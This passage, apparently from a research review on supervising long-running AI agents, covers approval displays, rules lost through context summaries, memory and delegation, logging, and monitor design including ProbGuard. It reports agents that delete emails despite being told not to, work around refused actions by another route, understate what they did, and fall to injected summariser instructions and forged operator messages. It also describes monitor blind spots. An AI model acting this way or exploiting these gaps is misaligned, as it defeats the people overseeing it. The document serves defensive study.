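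The data cannot show whether people intervened when it mattered, because they include no count of the harmful actions that users missed. Some of the rise in interruptions would occur even if people were no more vigilant, since someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Claude itself classified task complexity and human involvement, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. On the API, Anthropic could examine only single calls, not whole runs. The data come from one provider, and the Claude Code findings mostly concern software, where errors are easier to find than in many other kinds of work.

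Interviews give a closer view of what supervision involves. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed its work afterwards, but rarely watched it in real time. When reviewing, they relied on four shortcuts:

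- They treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to check it, for instance in an unfamiliar programming language.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. One developer read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, but others let agents work freely on prototypes. The interviews can't measure how common each habit is or how many errors it lets through. Most participants worked at well-resourced firms and gave agents fairly small tasks, so they could more easily do without real-time monitoring.

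The later experiments and session logs suggest where the shortcuts fail. Agents dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps, so the plan is an unreliable record of what they did. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the errors that the visible tests didn't catch. Skimming an agent's closing message reveals little if the message mentions only one action in eleven.

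Together, these studies support two interpretations. One is that people start approving commands without reviewing them and then stop supervising in any meaningful way. The other is that experienced users stop focusing on harmless commands and focus instead on plans, problems and results. There is strong evidence that people approve commands without thinking, but much less evidence that what replaces this kind of approval catches serious errors. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents while the agents work, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and some gave both answers.

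Watching an agent and intervening is a reasonable way to supervise work that people can undo, but a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS needs a person's approval before it happens. To find out whether experienced users supervise well, researchers would have to plant known errors in the users' ordinary work and count how many the users catch.

### Judging an action late in a long run

When the report agent asks at step 8 to email its file, the reviewer needs to know that the file contains customer names and the recipient list includes an outside accountant. Hossain and colleagues tested how to present such information. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

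They divided 80 volunteers among four displays. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which would have violated the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Inputs, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
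| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it better is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the better arrangement, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Reviewers at work would see far fewer violations than these volunteers did, and might be less alert.

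The design still gives a useful list of what the report agent's reviewer needs. The screen should quote the manager's original restrictions and show the exact file and recipients, taken from the log, not the agent's description. It should then state that sending the file would share data from the customer table with someone outside the company. The reviewer should be able to open the steps that support this statement and see where information is missing. If the agent changes the file after approval, it has to ask again.

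A program has to work out the combined effect by tracking where the data came from, and any violation it misses won't appear on the screen. In tests, Hossain and colleagues' program detected 107 of 120 violations. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 of 80 with complete records but only 51 of 80 when some records were missing. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whether they saw the full log or the rearranged version.

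The reviewer also needs options besides yes and no. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents favour reversible actions, such as drafts and dry runs. If the report agent drafts an email, the reviewer can remove the accountant from the list or the customer names from the file without cancelling the task.

Finally, a person who refuses a request has to make clear what they are forbidding. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several of a coding agent's requests. The agent stopped asking but continued in another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. If the manager refuses the email to the accountant, the agent might upload the same file to a shared site instead. Saying "do not share customer names outside the company" rather than "do not send this email" would cover the upload and any other route.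 The manager can add this broader refusal to the policy engine so that it also applies to later actions.

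## Keeping rules in force across sessions and between agents

A manager who forbids sending customer names outside the company expects the rule to hold next week and next quarter. It will hold if the policy engine stores it. Often, though, a rule exists only as a sentence in the conversation. That sentence can change when the program replaces old history with a summary, when the agent writes notes for later sessions, or when sub-agents get their instructions from an agent instead of the manager. A safety rule can then lose its force during a run although nobody has withdrawn it, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*.

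In their definition, a rule has force if it is available when the agent acts, applies to the authority the agent is using, and can be checked against what the action would do. The system must also keep enough of a record to show afterwards why it allowed the action.

### One rule through three handovers

Suppose the manager tells the quarterly-report agent to send nothing outside the company without approval. The table tracks this rule through three handovers, using invented but plausible wording.

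| Where the rule is | Wording | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's message | "Send nothing outside the company without approval." | |
| Context summary, partway through the run | "Draft finished. The manager will approve the report before it goes out." | The rule covers only the report, not searches, uploads or other emails |
| Note in persistent memory, end of the session | "The manager approved sending the report to the distribution list." | One approval reads like a standing permission |
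| Instructions to a sub-agent, next quarter | "Confirm the refund figures with the outside accountant. The distribution list is approved." | The sub-agent may email unpublished figures without asking anyone |

Someone who compared each row only with the one above might accept every change. But by the last row, one rule no longer reaches the sub-agent, so the sub-agent can break it.

### The deleted inbox

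In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which by her account removed the instruction. The agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails before she reached the computer and killed its processes.

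The account is based on Yue's posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes the events as reported. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. But Yue's question had repeated the instruction, so the reply is weak evidence about what the summary contained.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025. The agent could list, read and delete emails, but had instructions to suggest deletions and not act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the program summarised it, then sent the agent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

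The agent deleted no emails in any of the 100 sessions before the summary, but deleted some in 30 of them afterwards. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%). It also did so in 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the rule (8%). The agent deleted nothing in the other 47 sessions where the rule was missing, so a run without violations is weak evidence that the agent still has its rules.

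### What context summaries leave out

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested a rule against emailing anyone outside the company's domain, much like the report agent's rule. The email task was one of nine that Chen ran three times on each of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. With the rules in full view, no model broke any of them. After one summary, the models broke them in 30% of runs overall and in 62% of runs on the email task. With no rules at all, the models did what the rules would have forbidden in 47% of runs overall.

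Chen then used a language model to judge which summaries still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it, but in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary omitted it. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in one of 15 runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in eight of 15 when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4. An operator who changes the model that writes summaries should therefore repeat the safety tests, even if the agent stays the same.

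Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules that a model's training doesn't cover, such as spending limits or a ban on emailing a particular accountant. They rose by only 6 points for rules that match the model's training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

Chen's summaries were deliberately short. In a separate test, 88% of rules survived when the summary was limited to 300 words, but only 23% when it was limited to 15. Real coding agents write longer summaries. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined these in runs lasting up to several hours. The agents had to rebuild existing software under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of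 the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

The losses accumulate because each summary draws on the previous one and nothing restores a missing rule. The 200-step run described earlier would go through four summaries if the context were summarized every time it reached 100,000 tokens. The losses also vary widely between models: of the three rules, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

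The scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 hardly depended on how often the program summarised, so good work is not evidence that the rules are still in place. However, the cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so the study shows that rules disappear but not that their disappearance caused the cheating.

Salle and colleagues also took 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found 81% of them in the next summary. The summaries omitted 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what not to do or touch. An agent can often recover what it was building from the files on disk, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

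In their wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found a much lower average, with summaries keeping only 17% of the rules. They used mostly small open models and usually placed a single instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, much of it combined from separate conversations. The 81% figure is probably closer to what users of good coding agents experience, but more than a third of prohibitions disappeared even in those tests. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, which may write better summaries.

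### Rules that remain in view

Agents also break rules that are still in the context window. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models in a simulated debugging session. Early in the session, the agent read a file with eight rules about its responses. Three required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. In the main condition, the program also added 20 tool descriptions totaling about 10,000 tokens.

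Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Two of the other three models with detailed data showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B rarely broke any rule. The amount of text in the context predicted failures better than the number of turns did.

The difference may arise because the model can copy the incident number from its earlier responses, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves nothing to copy. Gamage acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether bans on disclosing data weaken at the same rate as bans on bullet points. Even so, an operator who sees a required tag at the top of every response can't conclude from it that the agent is obeying its prohibitions.

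Models also follow a smaller share of their instructions when they are given more of them. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalysed a test in which 24 model configurations had to follow lists of keyword instructions. The configurations followed 92–100% of the instructions when given 10, but 7–69% when given 500. Few companies would give an agent 500 rules at once, but instruction files tend to grow as people add to them after each incident.

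An average compliance rate can also hide rules that agents never follow. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared instruction files in software projects with the changes that coding agents actually made. Agents followed 54% of the 2,053 instructions in every relevant change and 37% in none. The median instruction had only three relevant changes, so many of these results could be due to chance. Still, the split is a reason to test each important rule separately.

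### Notes that become rules

After deleting Yue's emails, the OpenClaw agent wrote a new rule into its memory file. The rule required the agent to show a plan and get approval, and banned "autonomous bulk operations on email, messages, calendar, or anything external". This covers more systems than Yue's instruction did. But Yue had forbidden the agent to take any action until told to, and in a later session the agent could read the ban on bulk operations as permission to delete one email at a time.

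Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that a memory file survives compaction. The copy in the context window may not. When Chen delivered rules as memory entries and then summarised the conversation, violations rose by 45 percentage points. They did not rise when the rules were in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the program did not summarise. A memory file therefore protects a rule only if the program loads the rule again after each summary.

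An agent can also mistake an instruction in outside content for a standing rule, save it to memory, and still follow it in later sessions when that content is no longer there. *MemHarmBench* (2026) studies this failure. Suppose the competitor's web page contains an instruction to copy all reports to a certain address for verification. If the agent saves this as a reporting requirement, it will find the requirement beside the manager's own instructions in next quarter's run. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes such memory as "silently authoritative" and recommends separate controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting it.

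Repeated rewriting causes further damage. In one test from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that kept rewriting its notes reached 43.2% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for an agent that only added new notes and 76.6% for one that used the raw records. The test measured task performance, not obedience to rules, but a rule that an agent rewrites every quarter could degrade in the same way.

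Even an accurate note can go out of date. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data analysis in which an instruction to round figures to the nearest thousand stays in the context after later revisions mean it no longer applies. Similarly, the report agent's notes might still list an approved recipient who has left the accounting firm.

### What a sub-agent receives

Delegation can reduce the need for summaries, because what a sub-agent reads stays out of its parent's context. But *Lost in Delegation* (2026) shows that the two agents then have to tell each other everything that matters. In one example, a sub-agent could not open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors. It did not report this to its parent, which kept sending requests that were blocked for the same reason.

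Rules can also get lost when a parent agent delegates to a sub-agent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary sub-agent in Claude Code starts with a fresh context, although users can create a "fork" that inherits the whole conversation. The orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, give sub-agents the parent's tools and permissions unless a configuration file overrides them. In a system that combines both defaults, a sub-agent receives, for example, the parent's ability to send email but not its rule about email.

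Splitting a task into small pieces can also hide its purpose. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested 80 risky tasks in which a GPT-5 agent delegated work to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent that operated a computer screen. The GPT-5 agent refused 5 of the tasks when it delegated a few steps at a time and 15 when it had to delegate the whole task at once. Delegating the whole task required writing out the full plan, which made the danger more obvious. Most of the tasks still went ahead in both cases.

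Warnings can also be lost when a sub-agent reports to its parent. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), a store of files contained a forged claim with no record of its source. A strong model that read the file itself detected the missing source and almost never accepted the claim. When a weaker sub-agent read the file and reported back, only 96 of 180 reports mentioned the missing source, and the parent accepted the claim 75 times. Sub-agents as strong as the parent caused no extra errors. The experiment did not control what the reports left out, so it cannot prove that the omissions caused the errors. But an operator who uses cheaper sub-agents should test them together with the parent, not just the parent alone.

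### Comparing the remedies

The measured effects come from different tests, so the rows below do not rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Check data outside the model whenever it moves | Runs that exposed data fell from 68.9% to 5.7% | Li and colleagues, replay of 4,979 recorded runs |
| Reinsert the exact rule after every summary | Violations fell from 30% to 0% | Chen, seven models |
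| Repeat the rule once after a summary | Sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30% to 13% | Wang and colleagues, inbox experiment |
| Keep a separate list of the user's rules | Correct choices rose from about 54% to 93–96% | Wang and colleagues, questions with two options |
| Track constraints and versions of data | Average accuracy rose from 47.1% to 54.1% | Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 on long data analyses |

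Holding a rule outside the model's context gives the strongest protection, because no summary can remove it. If the mail service won't send the email without the manager's approval, a misleading note in the agent's memory can't change that. Li and colleagues propose storing each rule with an identifier, a version number, a scope, an expiry date and a condition that a program can check. A digital signature reveals any later change. Before an important action, the program confirms that the agent is working from the current version, that its permission covers the action, that the data may go to the intended destination, and that every rule's condition holds. It then records the decision.

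Their replay shows why the program has to check more than the final output. A filter on final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but 68.8% of runs still exposed data in messages between agents. The strictest version of their system, however, removed all the information that the agents were allowed to share. The test used recorded runs, so it could not show how agents would react to having data removed, and it did not cover delegation. Li and colleagues accept that an instruction such as "be careful with this data" may have to remain in a written policy or be referred to a person.

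Rules that a program can't check have to stay in the context, and reinserting them helps. Chen's method, called constraint pinning, stores a rule's exact text separately from the history and adds it back after every summary, which takes about 47 tokens. Agents using this method completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary context, so pinning did not make them overcautious. The single reminder in the inbox experiment worked less well. In at least one session, the summary had already changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so the reminder conflicted with the rest of the context.

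To identify which rules to keep, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing rules to a list, which the program attached to the summary. Without the list, the agents chose little better than chance. Because the small model reads only user messages, it would miss a rule that the agent found in a policy document. Reinserting a long list would also bring back the problem of too many instructions, so it makes sense to reserve this method for rules that no program can enforce.

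Attackers can target both the summary and the reinserted rule. A web page might tell the summarising model to leave out policy notes to save space. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted Chen's standard version of this attack, but broke the rules in 65% of runs when the injected text appealed to the length limit. Pinning the rule defeated the standard attacks, but a recent forged operator message cancelling the rule still led to violations in 17% of runs. Labelling the rule as one that no message could override reduced this to 10%. To close the gap, the operator needs a way to change rules outside the conversation.

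Version numbers and expiry dates help keep agents from relying on outdated permissions. The manager's approval could expire after one email, so that next quarter's agent has to ask again. A prohibition, however, should stay in force until someone withdraws it, so its date should only prompt a review. The gain that Liao and colleagues measured was in correct analysis, so it is only indirect evidence that versioning keeps agents within their rules.

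In the replay by Li and colleagues, the program also checked what agents wrote to shared memory, and the share of runs that exposed data there fell from 46.7% to 2.7%. It checked for sensitive data but not for notes that turn one approval into a standing permission. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking each entry before the agent stores it, recording where it came from, and keeping an unchangeable log from which an operator can restore earlier versions. Having a person review every note would recreate the approval fatigue described earlier. For the report agent, the manager could review only notes that state a rule, a permission or a recipient, perhaps a handful each quarter. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which a control on retrieval reduced leaks but also led the agent to share less of what it was allowed to share.

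The case for limiting delegated authority is based on reasoning, because none of the tests in the table measured its effect. A sub-agent should have no permission that its parent lacks, and any condition on the parent's permission should also apply to the sub-agent. If a parent may send email only with the manager's approval, it must not be able to give a sub-agent unconditional access to email or approve the email itself. A sub-agent usually needs far fewer permissions than its parent. The sub-agent that checks refunds, for example, could have read access to the refunds table and no email tool.

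The operator should set these limits in the sub-agent's tools and credentials, not just in its instructions. In Claude Code, some of the parent's permissive modes override the sub-agent's own permission mode, so the handbook recommends listing the allowed tools. It also recommends instructions that state the exact question, the permitted sources and actions, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The program can add the manager's rule word for word, so the sub-agent does not depend on the parent's paraphrase.

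### Agents from several organisations

These remedies assume that one company controls every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when that isn't true. Its framework, which Australia's industry department funded, has three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can control the whole system alone. In open environments, agents interact over public infrastructure with no central authority.

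Suppose the outside accountant's firm uses its own agent to receive the quarterly report. The company can hold the email until the manager approves it. Once the email is sent, the company cannot reinsert its rule into the other firm's agent, inspect that agent's memory or prevent it from passing the report to a third firm. It could agree with the accounting firm on rules for further sharing and access to logs, but it would have to rely on the firm to apply them. With an unknown agent on the open web, the company's only dependable control is deciding what to send.

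Any such agreement also has to cover altered versions of the data. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) builds a test around a rule that material may not pass between organisations without approval, unless someone has authorised a cleaned version. In the test, the agent can transform the material before delegating the task. Similarly, the report agent might condense the report into five bullet points and treat them as new, unrestricted text. The rule needs to state whether it also covers summaries of the report.

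Dividing work among agents also makes the reasoning harder to follow, even within one company. A sub-agent's message may give a conclusion without most of the evidence behind it, so a reviewer has to reconstruct the argument from several action histories. Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents may drift into forms people cannot understand, that agents may hide signals in ordinary-looking messages, and that people may be unable to intervene fast enough. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence about such failures. The framework identifies who is in a position to act on each risk, but for some risks it finds no existing organisation that can.

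## Recording and monitoring long runs

A reviewer can follow a decision through several agents only if the surrounding programs recorded what each agent did. In the coding sessions described earlier, the agents' closing messages mentioned about one action in eleven, so their own accounts are a poor substitute. The programs have to write the record during the run, in a log the agents have no permission to change.

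### What a usable record holds

For the quarterly report, a usable record would contain at least these entries:

| Entry | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Report agent 3.2, with its exact model and settings | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Request | The manager's exact words | What the manager authorised |
| Each action, with its input and result | The database query and the table it returned | Where the data in the email came from |
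| Rule version and verdict | External email rule, version 7: ask a person | Whether the rule was wrong or the program failed to apply it |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and what was on the screen | Whether the approver saw the accountant's address |
| Changes to memory and context | The old and new text of a note, and every context summary | When one approval turned into a standing permission |
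| Delegation | The exact instructions to a sub-agent and its reply | Which agent introduced an error |

Developers can easily overlook the summaries that replace an agent's earlier context. An investigator needs both the summary and the history it replaced to understand what the agent did next. Codex encrypts its summaries, which leaves this part of the record incomplete.

Text takes up little space if the program stores each entry only once. At about four characters per token, the 200-step run from earlier takes up 1.6 megabytes. If the program instead saves the whole prompt at every step, the same run takes up 160 megabytes. Over 250 working days, a company with 400 such runs a day would accumulate 160 gigabytes with the first method or 16 terabytes with the second. Screenshots and copies of files would add to either figure.

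Reading the records costs much more. Having a model read all 400 runs once would cost $1,280 a day at Fable's uncached price. People would need 8,000 hours to read them, at 20 hours per run. OpenAI's review of past agent activity for unauthorised access reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day (The Indian Express, *When AI agents slip the leash*).

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) recommend recording only some reasoning steps and tool calls. They point to network security, where engineers log perhaps one data packet in a thousand. That method works better for counting traffic than for checking rules that depend on earlier actions. If a company logs a random tenth of an agent's actions, it will record both the database read and the later email in only one in a hundred of the runs that contain them. Keeping every action from a tenth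 of the runs takes the same space and preserves the sequences, but leaves nothing to investigate if the harm occurs in an unrecorded run. For the report agent, the company can afford to keep everything and read only some of it.

Full records create a privacy problem. The log of a quarterly run contains the customer names, the unpublished revenue and the text of the email, so anyone who can read the log can see data that the agent's permissions were meant to protect. Srikumar and Nguyen want the log format to specify from the start what to log, who can see it and how long to keep it. A company could store the customer table separately under stricter access and put only a reference in the log. It could also delete the table after some months and keep the list of actions, but an investigator would then know that names had left the company without knowing whose.

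The records may also belong to several companies. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Data on the agents' activity is spread among organisations that don't share it. With the report agent, the model provider might hold the model calls, a cloud company might hold the sandbox logs, and the accountant's firm might have the only record of what happened to the email after it arrived. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format that states which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. A common run number would also help investigators match entries from different companies. Neither measure would oblige a company to hand over its logs, so the operator has to secure access by contract before anything goes wrong.

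### Ways of reading a long run

The simplest monitor examines one action at a time. It is fast enough to block an action, and its total work grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But it misses harm that comes from a combination of actions, such as reading customer data and then sending an external email, unless it also keeps running values like those in the policy engine.

A monitor with a sliding window reads, say, the last 50 actions and moves forward as the agent works. It will catch an email sent 20 steps after the read, but not one sent 180 steps later. Windows that overlap by half cover each action about twice, so checking the 200-step run takes roughly 800,000 tokens. Moving the window forward one action at a time would take nearly 20 million.

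A monitor that reads a summary has less to process, but it misses whatever the summary leaves out. In the tests described earlier, coding agents' summaries dropped more than a third of prohibitions, and a monitor that hasn't been given a prohibition can't detect violations of it. An operator can partly avoid this by giving the monitor the rules separately and using the summary only to find passages worth reading in the original.

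The last option is for the monitor to read the whole recorded history. If it waits until the end of the run, it is too late to stop an action such as sending an email. Rereading the full history after every action would take about as much compute as running the agent. A complete history of one agent also leaves out what other agents did.

Long histories also cause some models to fail at monitoring. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two of them were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. The average over all seven declined smoothly with length, a pattern that matched none of the individual models. A company that tests its monitor only on ten-step runs therefore has little idea how well it will work on 200-step runs.

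The same study included transcripts from which a monitor couldn't distinguish the two kinds of case by reading a single session. Accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% however long the transcript was. The monitors did better when they had a pair of transcripts to compare and a rule to apply. The result fits the limit described earlier for a rule such as "the email reveals nothing about revenue".

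A model that judges single steps well may not judge whole runs well. *StepGuard* (2026) compared guard models, which developers train to recognise unsafe behaviour. On whole runs, AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B was right 74.1% of the time and TS-Guard 71.5%. On single steps, AgentDoG fell to 52.5% while TS-Guard reached 84.0%. The two tests used different data, so they don't show that one task is harder, but the ranking of these two models depends on the task.

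### Risk that no single action reveals

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives an example from banking. One transfer of $4,800 is ordinary, but five in a row to the same destination may be structuring, which means splitting a large payment to stay below a regulatory threshold. An agent could have permission for each transfer, and a monitor that checked them one by one would approve all five.

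They propose allowing an action x only if

S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε

S(x) estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, based on its past behaviour and the quality of its results. The next three terms estimate risks that a single action doesn't reveal, and ε is a safety margin.

U(x) represents drift, a change in the agent's usual pattern of behaviour. The system measures it by using KL divergence to compare a sliding window of recent actions with a reference period. If p is the recent share of each type of action and q its usual share, the divergence is Σ p log₂(p/q), which is zero when the shares haven't changed. Suppose the report agent's actions are normally 50% database reads, 30% calculations, 15% web searches and 5% emails. If reads fall to 30% and emails rise to 25%, the divergence is about 0.36 bits. This measure would detect the extra emails, but it would stay at zero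 if the agent sent the usual number of emails to the wrong people.

SB(x) represents structural bias, such as blocking one group of customers more often than the rest. The system estimates it by comparing the two rates with a statistical test. RG(x) is the gap between how an action looks alone and what it means in sequence. The system estimates it by searching the session's history for known patterns, which is how it would find the five transfers. A window of 20 actions could miss them if the agent did other work in between, but a running total for each destination would reach $24,000 however far apart they were.

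The framework also tries to predict when the agent will leave its safe range. It combines its estimates in an index from −1 to +1 and extends the recent trend in a straight line. Marín and Chaudhary argue that an agent may cross a limit within hundreds of operations after its behaviour starts to change. They partly base this on a simulation of 847 workflows in which task success fell by 42%, with a median onset at 73 interactions. This is evidence of declining performance, which is different from breaching a safety limit.

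Each stage of Marín and Chaudhary's system can only tighten the decisions of earlier stages. This prevents an attacker from using one stage to undo another's refusal, but it also means that mistaken refusals accumulate. If five stages each wrongly block 1% of good actions independently, the system blocks almost 5% of them. Marín and Chaudhary present the inequality as a design principle, conjecture that the three terms are complete, and leave measurements to later work. They make a good case for keeping session history but don't yet show that this particular formula works.

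### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitor that seems accurate on single steps can produce many false alarms on long runs. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, independently of one another. The chance that a harmless 500-step run triggers at least one alarm is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

If a monitor wrongly flags one step in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm in about 18% of harmless 200-step runs. A company with 400 such runs a day would have alarms on about 73 of them. To flag only 1% of harmless 500-step runs, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one step in 50,000. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in unusual runs, which would lower the share of runs affected but not the total number of alarms. At one error per 1,000 steps, there would still be an average of one alarm for every two 500-step runs.

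When violations are rare, most of a monitor's alerts can be false. Suppose that 100 of a million runs are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones.

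A second check on the flagged runs can remove most of the false alerts. If it has the same error rates as the first monitor and its errors are independent, it passes on 81 bad runs and about 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining alerts are real. Reviewing them would take about 30 hours. However, the two checks together miss 19 bad runs, compared with 10 for the first monitor alone. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because two models may misread the same ambiguous log in the same way.

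### ProbGuard

Most monitors detect problems that have already happened or are about to. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the group that built AgentSpec, is designed to estimate the danger earlier. The system works in three stages.

Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Three facts give at most eight states, and the experts exclude the impossible ones. Every situation the robot can get into then corresponds to one of the remaining states.

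Next, the system translates recorded runs into sequences of these states and counts how often each state follows another. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on next 31 times (16.85%). A transition missing from the recordings may still be possible, so the household version adds one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible. With three possible next states, an unseen one would get a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%. With only 30 visits, it would get 3%, mostly because of the added count rather than the robot's behaviour.

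Finally, while the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards. It intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ means a stricter monitor. The calculation is like the earlier one for the seven-state report agent, except that the probabilities come from recordings and the monitor looks up the result again at every step. Suppose that in 12% of runs where customer names enter the draft, the report agent later sends them outside the company. The probability of staying safe is then 0.88, so a monitor with θ = 0.9 would intervene when the names entered the draft, before the agent sent any email.

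Wang, Wei and colleagues tested a simulated household agent, based on GPT-4o-mini, with a monitor that either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it reconsider.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
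| Warn and reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe behaviour, but mainly by blocking most of what the agent did, safe or unsafe. At least 87% of runs ended with neither an unsafe outcome nor a finished task. Warning the agent kept about 80% of the original completions and removed about 65% of the unsafe runs. This is more useful to an operator, although one run in seven was still unsafe and the method relies on the model to heed the warning.

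The second test used Apollo, an automated driving system that contains no language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. ProbGuard gave a warning before every one. At θ = 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, three of them less than a second ahead, with no false alarms on safe drives. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but the monitor also flagged every safe drive at that setting, and 75% of them at 0.5. The 15.84-second warning is therefore the fairer figure to quote, though it is the best of the seven results.

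The system is fast enough. Once it has calculated the probabilities in advance, a lookup for the household agent takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states. Collecting enough data is harder. Wang, Wei and colleagues recorded 30 runs per task or scenario. To guarantee with 95% confidence that an estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth, they would have needed at least 185 runs, which would take 46 years for an agent that writes a quarterly report. A stronger form of the guarantee would have required about 100,000 runs in some cases.

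The model also assumes that the future depends only on the current state. If the experts define states that don't record whether the report agent has read the revenue figures, the monitor will assign the same risk to a web search before and after the agent reads them. The statistical guarantee covers errors in estimating the probabilities, not a poor choice of states. For an open-ended agent with new tools and unfamiliar tasks, choosing the states is probably the hardest part.

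### Finding the faulty step afterwards

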